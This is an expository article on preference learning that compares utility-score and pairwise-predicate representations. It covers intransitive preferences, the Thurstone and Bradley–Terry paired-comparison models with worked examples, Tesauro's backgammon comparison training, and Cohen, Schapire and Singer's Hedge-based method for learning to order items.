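# Preference Learning with Pairwise Predicates and with Utility Scores

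## Two ways to represent preferences

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that predicts which options a person, or some other judge, would choose over others. The options may be web pages, meals, political candidates or written answers. A learning system uses a record of past judgements to order options that the record does not cover. This requires an internal representation of preference, and two are in common use. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's *Preference Learning* distinguishes evaluating options one at a time from comparing them with each other, and Benavoli and Azzimonti's *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2026) still divides the field this way.

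A utility function, or score, U assigns each option a real number, and sorting the options by these numbers ranks them. A preference predicate Q takes two options and indicates which one is preferred. Depending on the method, Q(a, b) may be 1 or 0, the probability that a is preferred to b, or a signed number that is positive when a is preferred.

Any utility function U defines a pairwise predicate in which a beats b when U(a) > U(b). If U gives options A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. For ten options, ten scores determine all 45 pairwise comparisons.

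A predicate that comes from scores is also antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two options reverses the verdict. For signed values, Q(b, a) = −Q(a, b), and for probabilities, the two answers sum to 1. (Economists call the signed version skew-symmetry. In order theory, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), "antisymmetry" instead means that two options can each be at least as good as the other only if they are the same option.) An ordinary two-class learner does not guarantee antisymmetry, because it treats (a, b) and (b, a) as unrelated inputs. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) lists it among the properties that a designer must enforce explicitly. One way, used in *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023), is to train any two-input function f and use the difference f(a, b) − f(b, a), which changes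 sign when the options are swapped.

An antisymmetric predicate may not be equivalent to a score, because its preferences can form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a matching utility function would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. Cycles are common among the possible patterns of verdicts. Three options allow eight antisymmetric patterns of yes-or-no verdicts, of which six are orders and two are cycles. Ten options allow about 35 trillion patterns, but only about 3.6 million of them are orders without ties.

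Signed preference strengths are differences in a utility score exactly when they add up for every three options, so that Q(A, C) = Q(A, B) + Q(B, C). *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) gives a cycle that fails this test, with Q(A, B) = Q(B, C) = 1/2 but Q(A, C) = −1/2 instead of 1. If the strengths do add up, setting U(a) = Q(a, o) for any reference option o gives a score that reproduces every margin. This test is stricter than transitivity, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Strengths of 1, 1 and 5 for the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C fail the test, but scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C still predict every winner correctly.

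Cycles also occur in human judgements. Decision theorist Peter Fishburn's mathematical survey *Preference Structures and Their Numerical Representations* (1996) covers such cases in its last section, *Nontransitive Preferences*. In a 1954 experiment, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off; another was intelligent, very good looking and poor; the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Each partner beats one of the others on two of the three attributes, so choosing whoever wins on more attributes produces a cycle. Seventeen students gave exactly that cycle, and the other 45 had transitive preferences. Youmbi cites a higher share in consumer data, from an analysis of a Spanish expenditure survey in which more than 65% of consumers failed a transitivity criterion.

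People disagree about whether a learner should reproduce such patterns. The classic argument against them is the money pump. A stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays ten cents to trade A for C, ten more to trade C for B, and ten more to get A back, and could go on paying forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument assumes each preferred trade is worth losing some money, regardless of earlier trades. Fishburn rejects transitivity as a test of rationality because, he argues, reasonable people sometimes hold cyclic preferences "that account for their true feelings." A designer who agrees with Fishburn has a reason to use a predicate, while one who regards cycles as mistakes may prefer a score because it removes them.

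### When a score exists

For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other, so ties are allowed. One such function scores each option by the number of options it strictly beats. In the three-option cycle, this method gives every option a score of 1, so all three preferences are lost.

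Fishburn extends the result to countably infinite sets in *Ordinal measurement*, another section of the survey. Each group of equally good options gets a different weight from the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each option's score is the total weight of the groups ranked below it. The weights have a finite sum, so every score is finite.

For uncountable sets, there must also be a countable set of reference options such that, whenever a beats b, some reference option is no better than a and no worse than b. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this result to Garrett Birkhoff and Gerard Debreu. Debreu's counterexample is a preference that ranks pairs of real numbers by the first coordinate, using the second only to break ties. It is complete and transitive, but it has no score. If it had one, then for every real number x the score of (x, 1) would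 exceed the score of (x, 0), and some rational number would lie in the gap. The gaps for different values of x do not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many gaps and only countably many rationals.

This exception matters little in practice for machine learning, because any set of options a computer can store is countable. Failures of transitivity and completeness are the serious obstacles.

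Completeness fails when two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids in Giza would be preferable to the extinction of the giant panda. Any two real numbers can be compared, so utility scores must either rank these options or tie them. A tie implies that any slight improvement to one option would make it preferred, but someone who is truly torn might remain torn after the improvement.

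Utility scores can partly accommodate incomparable options. A one-way score requires U(a) > U(b) whenever a beats b, but a higher score does not imply a preference. According to Fishburn, a countable set admits such a score exactly when the relation has no cycles. Alternatively, one can keep a family of utility functions and count a as at least as good as b only if all of them agree, an approach that Mandler contrasts with ranking criteria by priority. Two options with scores (2, 1) and (1, 2) are then incomparable. Pairwise predicates do not automatically represent incomparability either. A yes-or-no predicate that obeys antisymmetry always makes one option the winner, and if a predicate returns a probability instead, 0.5 could reflect a tie, incomparability or ignorance.

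Indifference raises a related problem. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first cup from the last. A score can allow for this with a threshold, so that a beats b only when U(a) − U(b) exceeds a fixed amount.

### Two-argument functions in economics

Economists studied signed predicates well before machine-learning researchers began to train them. Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, showed that a continuous numerical function can represent a class of non-transitive preferences, and that a consumer's demand still follows from maximising it within a budget. Youmbi reproduces an example of Shafer's for bundles of three goods:

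r(x, y) = √(x₂/y₁) + ln x₃ − √(y₂/x₁) − ln y₃

A positive value of r(x, y) means that the consumer prefers x to y. The function is antisymmetric and increases whenever bundle x gains more of any good, yet the preferences it represents can form a cycle. For the bundles X = (1, 1, 4), Y = (1, 4, 1) and Z = (1/4, 1, 14), r(X, Y) ≈ 0.39, r(Y, Z) ≈ 0.36 and r(Z, X) ≈ 0.25, so the consumer prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

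Fishburn applied the same idea to lotteries, using a function φ(p, q) that is antisymmetric and linear in each lottery separately. In effect, φ averages a comparison of outcomes over independent draws from p and q. If that comparison is u(x) − u(y), the model reduces to expected utility, but other comparisons allow cyclic preferences. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) extends the model to choices whose results depend on the state of the world, comparing them state by state.

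Fishburn illustrates the difference with an example that has four equally likely states. The first act pays $10,000, $9,000, $8,000 and $7,000 in those states, the second pays $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 and $10,000, and the third and fourth continue the rotation. Expected utility theory ranks all four acts equally. But the first act beats the second by $1,000 in three states and loses by $3,000 in the fourth. Suppose φ depends only on the difference between the two payoffs. A person for whom the three small gains outweigh the one large loss will then prefer each act to the next, and the fourth to the first. The cycle runs the other way for a person for whom the loss outweighs the gains.

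### Object ranking and label ranking

Either representation can be used for object ranking or label ranking. In object ranking, the learner orders any set of items described by features, such as the pages a search engine retrieves. In label ranking, the set of items is fixed and their order depends on an input, which the features describe. For example, the learner might rank the same five candidates for each voter, given the voter's age and occupation.

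*Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2008) lists a representative method for each of the four combinations of task and representation: comparison training, by Gerald Tesauro; "learning to order things," by William Cohen, Robert Schapire and Yoram Singer; constraint classification, by Sariel Har-Peled, Dan Roth and Dav Zimak; and the paper's own method, ranking by pairwise comparison.

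| | Utility functions | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Object ranking** | One function U(x) over all objects: comparison training | One predicate Q(x, x′) over pairs of objects: learning to order things |
| **Label ranking** | One function Uᵢ(x) for each label: constraint classification | One predicate Mᵢⱼ(x) for each pair of labels: ranking by pairwise comparison |

In the bottom row, x is the voter, not a candidate. Five candidates require five utility functions or ten predicates. The two candidates a predicate compares are given in its index, not its inputs. Methods in the right-hand column also need a step that combines the pairwise results into a single order.

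### Data and model are separate choices

All four methods in the table learn from comparisons. The columns differ in whether the learned function evaluates one option or two, which is separate from the form of the training data. Comparisons can train a utility function. In Tesauro's method, for example, a network learns from pairs of game positions and then evaluates single positions. A predicate can also be trained on ratings, since any two unequal ratings by the same judge yield a comparison. In the literature, "pairwise" may refer to either the data or the model, which makes the two easy to confuse.

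A model that takes two items as input still uses a utility function if its decision reduces to comparing two separately computed numbers. *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019) presents DirectRanker, a network that receives two documents and decides which is more relevant. Both documents pass through identical subnetworks, and the output unit takes a weighted difference of the subnetworks' outputs, with no constant term and with an activation function that preserves the sign. The winner is therefore always the document whose outputs have the larger weighted sum, and that sum is a utility function. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this design with CmpNN, a comparison network that assigns no score to individual items and can therefore learn non-transitive preferences.

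*Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* tests the consequences on synthetic data. The simulated preferences combined a difference of scores with an antisymmetric interaction between the two items, which no difference of scores can express. Small networks of the same depth and width learned either a predicate or a score. The predicate was clearly more accurate when the interaction was strong, and the gap narrowed as the interaction weakened. Because the experimenters added the interaction themselves, the result shows that using a score reduces accuracy when preferences are non-transitive, but not how often real preferences are non-transitive.

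Hüllermeier and colleagues give two reasons for working with pairs, one about the data and one about the model. The first is that scores are hard to elicit, because even a single user struggles to keep to a consistent scale, and different users may have different scales. This is a good reason to collect comparisons, but a utility function can also be trained on them. The second is that a separate rule for each comparison will typically be easier to learn. Benavoli and Azzimonti caution, however, that a two-argument function has to be trained to satisfy properties such as transitivity, which takes a great deal of data.

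The form of the data changes what it means to learn a utility function. If the training set gives a score for each option, the task is regression, which means finding a function whose values are close to those scores. If it contains only comparisons, each example "a over b" imposes an inequality, U(a) − U(b) > 0, and the task is to find a function that satisfies as many of these inequalities as possible. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with an imaginary person, Alice, who compares temperatures for her home. She compares 19 of the 120 possible pairs of whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 °C. Many curves satisfy all 19 inequalities, so choosing among them requires further assumptions, for example that similar temperatures have similar utilities.

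Real comparisons may also contradict one another, in which case no utility function satisfies them all. A common response is to assume that the judge perceives each utility with some random error. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, sets the log-odds that one item is preferred to another equal to the difference between their scores. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) measures success by agreement with the true utility rather than with the noisy answers, so the test differs systematically from the training data.

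Inequalities also do not determine the scale of the scores. Replacing 2, 1 and 0 with 100, 1 and 0 leaves every comparison unchanged. Scores are ordinal if only their order carries meaning, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences do as well. The distinction matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility can have B for certain or a coin flip between A and C. They are indifferent under the first set of scores (1 against an average of 1) and take the coin flip under the second (1 against an average of 50). Error-free comparisons of A, B and C alone are not enough to determine which set of scores describes that person. Regression on ratings, by contrast, treats the gaps between ratings as meaningful from the outset.

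### Distances between rankings

Whichever representation a system uses, its output is often a ranking, and testing it requires a measure of how far that ranking lies from the correct one. The Kendall distance counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The Spearman distance takes the difference between each item's two positions, squares it, and adds up the squares. Let the correct order be A, B, C, D, and consider two wrong predictions:

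| Prediction | Reversed pairs | Kendall distance | Squared shifts of A, B, C, D | Spearman distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, D, C | A–B, C–D | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A, D | A–B, A–C | 2 | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 6 |

Both predictions get two pairs wrong, so their Kendall distances are equal. The Spearman distance is larger for the second, because squaring gives more weight to the two-place drop of A than to two separate one-place drops. Researchers often rescale both distances to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. With four items, the rescaled Kendall value is 1/3 for both predictions, and the rescaled Spearman value is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

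## Scores estimated from comparisons, 1927 to 1989

The gaps between scores can't be determined from error-free comparisons, but they can be estimated from inconsistent ones. A choice that splits 99 to 1 suggests a wider gap than one that splits 55 to 45. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a method of measurement in 1927.

### Thurstone's model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone supposes that an item, such as a specimen of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression each time a judge looks at it. The impressions follow a normal distribution around a typical value, which is the item's score. When comparing two items, the judge picks the one that makes the stronger impression on that occasion.

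Let s_A and s_B be the scores of two items, and ε_A and ε_B the random errors in how the judge perceives them. The judge picks A when s_A + ε_A > s_B + ε_B, which is the same as ε_B − ε_A < s_A − s_B. In the simplest version of the model, which Thurstone calls Case V, the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. Their difference is then Gaussian too, with standard deviation √2σ, so

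P(A over B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / √2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. To estimate scores, one reads the formula backwards. If A wins 75% of the time, then z is 0.674, and A's score is 0.674 × √2 ≈ 0.95 units above B's, with σ as the unit. The general law also allows a different standard deviation for each item and a correlation between the two errors, which would arise if a judge in a generous mood overrated both specimens.

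In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, Thurstone used this method to measure how serious people consider different crimes. At the University of Chicago, 266 students chose the more serious offence in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. For each pair, Thurstone converted the percentage of students who chose one offence over the other into a number of standard deviations. He added these up for each offence, so its position depended on its results against all the others. From the finished scale he predicted that 83% of the students would judge seduction more serious than forgery, and 82% had. Other predictions missed by six or seven percentage points, and a few by eight or nine. Thurstone called it a weak point in the argument that the variation came from differences between people, not from one person's changing impressions, as each student had judged each pair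 only once.

The scale also reversed the result of one direct comparison. In that comparison, 56% of the students judged homicide more serious than rape, but rape scored higher on the scale because of how the two offences fared against the other 17. Thurstone acknowledged that unreliable data might explain the discrepancy.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952 for taste tests, where no instrument can measure the quality of interest. They gave each item a positive number π, its "worth", and set

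P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), with s = ln π.

The odds of A over B are π_A/π_B, and the log-odds are s_A − s_B. Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula for chess tournaments in the late 1920s. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) describes the 1952 reasoning as a heuristic extension of the two-item case. Other researchers later derived the formula from random errors.

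That derivation replaces the Gaussian with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The judge's impression of A falls below x with probability F_A(x) = exp(−π_A e^−x). A wins when the impression of B is the lower of the two, so the probability that A wins is the average of F_B over all possible impressions of A:

P(A over B) = ∫ F_B(x) F_A′(x) dx = ∫ π_A e^−x exp(−(π_A + π_B) e^−x) dx = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

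The last step works because the integrand is π_A/(π_A + π_B) times the density of a Gumbel variable with worth π_A + π_B, and any density integrates to 1.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report a psychological rationale for each distribution, which they credit to Thompson and Singh (1967). If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches a Gaussian, and if it is the strongest of them, its distribution approaches a Gumbel for many common kinds of stimuli. The choice matters little in practice because the two curves are very similar. Bradley compares it to the choice between logit and probit curves in biological assays, and prefers the 1952 model because it has more extensions.

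### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 3 comparisons out of 4, B beats C in 2 out of 3, and nobody has compared A with C. The odds are 3 for A over B and 2 for B over C. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add, so odds multiply. The fitted odds of A over C are therefore 3 × 2 = 6, a probability of 6/7 or about 0.86. If C has a score of 0, B has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and A has ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Thurstone's model adds z-scores instead (0.674 + 0.431 = 1.105) and gives a probability of about 0.87.

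Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model follows if odds multiply in this way for every three items. This requirement is the additivity test for signed preference strengths, applied to log-odds. It is equivalent to requiring that a cycle be equally likely in either direction. In the example, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/14, and the probability of the three opposite results is 1/4 × 1/3 × 6/7, which is also 1/14. The model therefore allows cycles to occur by chance, but not more often in one direction than the other.

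Suppose judges then compare A with C, and A wins only half the time. No set of scores reproduces all three results, even with a different error distribution. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that both models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions, here 0.75.

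The usual way to find a compromise is maximum likelihood, which selects the scores that make the observed results most probable. For the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores at which each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With 12 comparisons of each pair, A has 15 wins, B has 11 and C has 10, and the fit is as follows:

| Pair | Observed wins | Observed proportion | Fitted probability |
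|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| A over C | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The scores are now 0.57 for A, 0.11 for B and 0 for C. Every fitted probability is wrong by 0.14, because the model spreads the contradiction evenly over the three pairs. It also predicts that A will usually beat C, which the direct comparisons do not support. The fit depends only on the total wins. If A had beaten B by 8 to 4, B had beaten C by 7 to 5 and A had beaten C by 7 to 5, the totals would still be 15, 11 and 10, and the scores would be the same.

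Bradley gives a simple procedure for finding the worths. It starts with equal values. For each item, it adds up n/(π_i + π_j) over the item's opponents j, where n is the number of times the two met, and divides the item's wins by this sum. It then rescales the new values to add to 1, and repeats. In the example, the worths of A, B and C go from 1/3 each to 0.42, 0.31 and 0.28 after one round, and settle at 0.45, 0.29 and 0.26. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the procedure converges.

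### Checking the fit

A statistician can test whether a single set of scores is adequate by comparing its fit with that of a model that gives every pair its own probability. For the three pairs above, the chi-squared statistic is about 2.9, below the usual 5% threshold of 3.84, so 12 comparisons per pair are too few to reject the Bradley–Terry model. With the same proportions in 120 comparisons per pair, the statistic would be about 29, and the test would clearly reject the model.

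Bradley applies the test to 372 judgements of four variations of a food product. The statistic is 2.02, below the 5% threshold of 5.99, so the test does not reject the model. The tasters never compared the third variation with the fourth, but the fitted worths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that the third would win about 62% of the time. In Bradley's experience, the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing. When it does not fit, often one or more products have a characteristic that the others lack, which may sway the judges whenever those products appear. The explanation for the cycles in Kenneth May's experiment is similar, since different attributes decided different comparisons there.

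Pooling judges' results can also hide disagreement between them. In an example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, judging each pair five times. The first taster's worths for the diets were 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, and the second's were 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. The pooled worths were 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, an order that neither taster's own results support. A further test attributed most of the apparent effect of diet to the disagreement between the tasters.

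### Scores without a zero point

Both formulas contain only the difference s_A − s_B, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons can therefore identify only the differences between scores. To get definite numbers, researchers fix one item's score at zero or make all the scores sum to zero. The unit is also a convention, set by the size of the random errors.

Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students in Vienna who chose between six foreign universities, two at a time. With Stockholm fixed at 0, Thurstone's model gives London 0.98 and Paris 0.56 (the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions). The probability of choosing London over Paris is then Φ(0.42) ≈ 0.66. Stockholm's zero means only that it came last. One student might like all six universities and another dislike them all, yet both could make the same choices. For the same reason,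 researchers cannot put the scores from two studies on one scale unless the studies share at least one item.

The method also fails when judges are too consistent. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Statisticians can keep it finite by penalizing extreme scores, but the gap between that item's score and the others then depends partly on the penalty. A gap between two scores measures how reliably judges choose one item over the other, which may differ from how much they would give up to get the item they prefer.

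### Scores computed from features

In the models so far, each item has its own free parameter, so an item that nobody has compared has no score. Estimating many separate scores also takes a lot of data. The number of random comparisons needed for N items grows at least in proportion to N log N, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024).

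Springall (1973), in *Response Surface Fitting Using a Generalization of the Bradley‐Terry Paired Comparison Model*, removed this restriction by computing scores from the items' properties. A response surface is a function that relates the settings of a product or process, such as the amounts of its ingredients, to a result. Springall's result was a subjective response, and one application was food testing. If item i has features x_i1, ..., x_iP, its score is

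s_i = β_1 x_i1 + ... + β_P x_iP

and the log-odds of i over j are β_1(x_i1 − x_j1) + ... + β_P(x_iP − x_jP). This is ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the differences between two items' features as inputs. The regression has no constant term, because a constant added to both scores cancels.

Suppose drink A has a sweetness of 6 and an acidity of 2, while B has 4 and 1. A comparison that A wins becomes a training example with the differences (2, 1) as inputs and the label "yes". If fitting many such examples gives weights of 0.8 for sweetness and −0.5 for acidity, A scores 3.8 and B scores 2.7, so A should win about 75% of the time. A new drink that nobody has tasted, with a sweetness of 5 and an acidity of 0, scores 4.0, so the model predicts that it will beat A 55% of the time.

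The model can also include features of the judge, but only if they affect some items more than others. A student's age would shift the scores of all six universities equally and cancel out of every comparison. In Cattelan's analysis, knowledge of a language favoured particular universities. A good knowledge of Italian raised Milan's score by about 1.0, and a good knowledge of French raised Paris's by about 0.65.

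Springall's scores are linear in the features. Later statisticians used flexible curves, and researchers now use neural networks. The large reward models that score language model outputs minimise the same logistic loss, although Sun and colleagues dispute that the Bradley–Terry model is necessary for this.

### Tesauro's comparison training

In machine learning, work on backgammon also combined pairwise data with a single-item score. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1987), in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained networks on positions that a human expert had rated. The networks played at an intermediate-to-advanced level, but the ratings were hard to collect. Rating every legal move, including the many bad ones, would take an expert a long time, and experts do not naturally think in absolute scores. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (1989),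 Tesauro therefore recorded only which move the expert chose. Each choice yields a set of comparisons in which the position after the chosen move is better than the position after each alternative.

Tesauro's network receives two positions, a and b, and learns to output 1 if a is better and 0 if b is better. To guarantee antisymmetry and transitivity, Tesauro built the network from two halves, one for each position, with no connections between them. The halves have identical internal weights, and their weights into the output unit are equal in size but opposite in sign. If f is the function each half computes, the output depends only on f(a) − f(b), so f is a utility function.

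After training, one half of the network can score single positions on its own. A program choosing among 20 legal moves then needs 20 evaluations and picks the move with the highest score. DirectRanker uses the same design for documents.

With a logistic output unit, this architecture is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes the score, though Tesauro cites none of the statistical literature on paired comparisons. Hüllermeier and colleagues credit Tesauro as the first to formalise learning utility functions from comparisons for object ranking. Springall's regression had the same structure 16 years earlier, but with a linear score instead of a network.

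The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. Tesauro divided the positions into five categories, trained a separate network for each, and set aside 200 positions per category for testing. Four categories covered phases in which one side was bringing its pieces home ("bearin") or taking them off the board ("bearoff"), and the fifth covered everything else. The table gives the proportion of test positions in which each network chose the same move as Tesauro.

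| Category | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Bearoff | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Bearin | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Opponent's bearoff | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Opponent's bearin | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| All other positions | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Tesauro considered the last row the most important because that category was the largest and hardest. In full games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, the new system won 64%, up from 59% for the older networks. Against Tesauro himself, the win rate rose from roughly 35% to 42%. The older system made a terrible blunder in about every other game, while the new one made fewer and less serious mistakes.

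The evidence for the new method is suggestive but not conclusive. With 200 test positions, a gain of seven percentage points is about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. The gain against Gammontool, over 500 and 2,000 games, is about two standard errors. The two systems also differed in more than their training data. The older networks had about 8,000 weights and an elaborate encoding of moves, while the new ones had about 300 weights and a simpler description of the final position. Hidden layers did not improve the new networks, so Tesauro reported results without them. The scores from these networks are therefore linear in the inputs, like Springall's. Both systems scored alternatives one at a time, so the experiment tests ratings against comparisons as training data, not a pairwise predicate against a utility function.

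Tesauro also expected the single-position scores to help with the doubling cube, which lets a player propose to double the stakes. But these scores have no fixed zero point, because anything common to all the moves available in a turn cancels out of the comparisons, including much of what determines who is winning. Such a score can pick the best move without indicating whether the player is ahead, so it would need calibration against the results of games before it could guide a doubling decision.

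## Learning a preference predicate and then an order, 1997 to 1999

Tesauro built transitivity into the network, which reduced it to a utility function. Other researchers trained predicates without that restriction. *Learning to Order BDD Variables in Verification*, a paper on checking hardware designs, describes two early examples. Utgoff and Clouse (1991) used a polynomial in the differences between two items' features. Broos and Branting (1994) used nearest neighbours. Their method gives a new pair the same preference as the most similar pair whose preference is known, measuring similarity by the sum of the distances between corresponding items. Preferences predicted this way can form a cycle, so a system that needs a ranked list can't simply sort the items.

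*Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) splits the task of ordering items into two stages. The system first learns a function PREF(u, v), with values from 0 to 1, that measures the certainty that item u should come before item v. It then looks for the order that agrees most with PREF. A 1997 conference paper of the same title presented the method without the proof that the second stage is hard.

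Their opening example is a program that sorts unread email. If a user skips two messages and opens the third, that is good evidence that the third belonged above the other two, but it doesn't show that the third is urgent, let alone how urgent.

### Combining ranking experts

PREF is a weighted sum of simpler predicates, which Cohen and colleagues call ranking experts. An expert can be any existing source of rankings, such as a search engine. Expert i gives each item u a number f_i(u) or leaves it unranked, and its vote on a pair is

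R_i(u, v) = 1 if f_i(u) > f_i(v), 0 if f_i(u) < f_i(v), and 1/2 if the two are tied or either is unranked.

With non-negative weights that sum to 1,

PREF(u, v) = w_1 R_1(u, v) + ... + w_N R_N(u, v)

Each expert's votes on (u, v) and (v, u) sum to 1, so PREF is antisymmetric. The votes depend only on the order of an expert's numbers, not on the gaps between them. This suits search engines, which often don't publish their scores and may use different scales when they do.

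Each expert alone is a utility function (apart from any items it leaves unranked), but the weighted sum may not be. Suppose three experts rank the items A > B > C, C > A > B, and B > C > A, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2. Then PREF(A, B) = 0.8, PREF(B, C) = 0.65 and PREF(C, A) = 0.55, so the combined preferences form a cycle even though each expert's are transitive.

The system learns the weights in rounds, for example one round per search query. In each round it combines the experts' votes, shows the user an order, and receives feedback F, a set of pairs (u, v) in which u should have come before v. The feedback can be incomplete or even contradictory. The loss of a predicate R is

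Loss(R, F) = 1 − (the average of R(u, v) over the pairs in F)

If R(u, v) is the probability of placing u before v, the loss is the probability of getting a randomly chosen feedback pair wrong. Each weight then changes by the rule

new w_i = w_i × β^Loss(R_i, F) / Z

where β is a constant between 0 and 1, and Z rescales the weights to sum to 1. A smaller β shifts weight away from poor experts faster. The rule is an application of Hedge, a general algorithm for dividing trust among advisers that Yoav Freund and Schapire published in 1997.

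*Learning to Order Things* gives an example with two experts and four items. Expert f scores b at 2, a at 1 and c at 0, and leaves d unranked. Expert g scores b and d at 2, c at 1 and a at 0. Expert f starts with a weight of 1/4 and expert g with 3/4. The user then reports that a should precede c and d should precede a. Expert f is right about the first pair and abstains on the second, which counts as 1/2, so its loss is 1 − (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.25. Expert g is wrong about the first pair and right about the second, so its loss is 0.5. With β = 0.5, the weight of f rises from 0.25 to 0.28, and the weight of g falls from 0.75 to 0.72.

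The loss of PREF in this round is 0.4375, which is the average of the experts' losses weighted by 1/4 and 3/4. The same holds in every round, because PREF is itself a weighted average of the votes. Freund and Schapire's guarantee for Hedge therefore applies directly:

total loss of PREF ≤ [ln(1/β) × (total loss of the best expert) + ln N] / (1 − β)

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, leaving out the rescaling by Z and starting each weight at 1/N. For any x between 0 and 1, β^x ≤ 1 − (1 − β)x. If PREF has loss L in some round, the sum therefore shrinks to at most 1 − (1 − β)L of its previous value, and this factor is at most e^(−(1 − β)L). After the last round, the sum is at most e^(−(1 − β) × (total loss of PREF)). It is also at least the best expert's weight, which is β^(total loss of the best expert) / N. Combining these two inequalities and taking logarithms gives the bound.

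Suppose there are 16 experts, 210 rounds and β = 0.5, and the best expert has an average loss of 0.10, or 21 in total. The total loss of PREF is then at most 1.39 × 21 + 5.5 ≈ 34.7, an average of about 0.165. The bound requires no assumption about how queries or feedback arise, and adding experts increases it only slightly because it grows with the logarithm of N, the number of experts. However, it compares PREF only with the best single expert, not with the best weighted combination of experts or with a utility function learned from the same feedback.

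### From PREF to an order

The user needs a list, so what matters in the end is the loss of the final order. Let DISAGREE be the sum of 1 − PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the order puts u above v. Cohen and colleagues show that

Loss(order, F) ≤ Loss(PREF, F) + DISAGREE / |F|

where |F| is the number of feedback pairs. To see why, take a feedback pair (u, v). If the order puts u above v, its loss on that pair is 0. If it puts v above u, its loss is 1, which equals [1 − PREF(u, v)] + [1 − PREF(v, u)] because the two values of PREF sum to 1. The bracket with PREF(u, v) is part of the loss of PREF, and the bracket with PREF(v, u) is part of DISAGREE. Adding up the pairs gives the inequality.

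Hedge keeps the loss of PREF low, so the ordering stage should make DISAGREE as small as possible. But the inequality gives only a weak guarantee about the final list. If a query returns 100 pages and only one is right, the feedback contains 99 pairs, but DISAGREE covers all 4,950. An average disagreement of just 0.02 per pair brings the last term to 1, and the bound is then uninformative because a loss can't exceed 1.

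Minimising DISAGREE is the same as maximising AGREE, the sum of PREF(u, v) over all pairs in which the order puts u above v. In the example with three experts, the order A, B, C has an agreement of 0.8 + 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.9, the highest of the six possible orders. When every expert ranks all the items without ties, the best order is the one with the smallest weighted total of Kendall distances to the experts' rankings. John Kemeny proposed a similar rule for elections in 1959, but his model requires complete, transitive rankings, while Cohen and colleagues allow experts to abstain.

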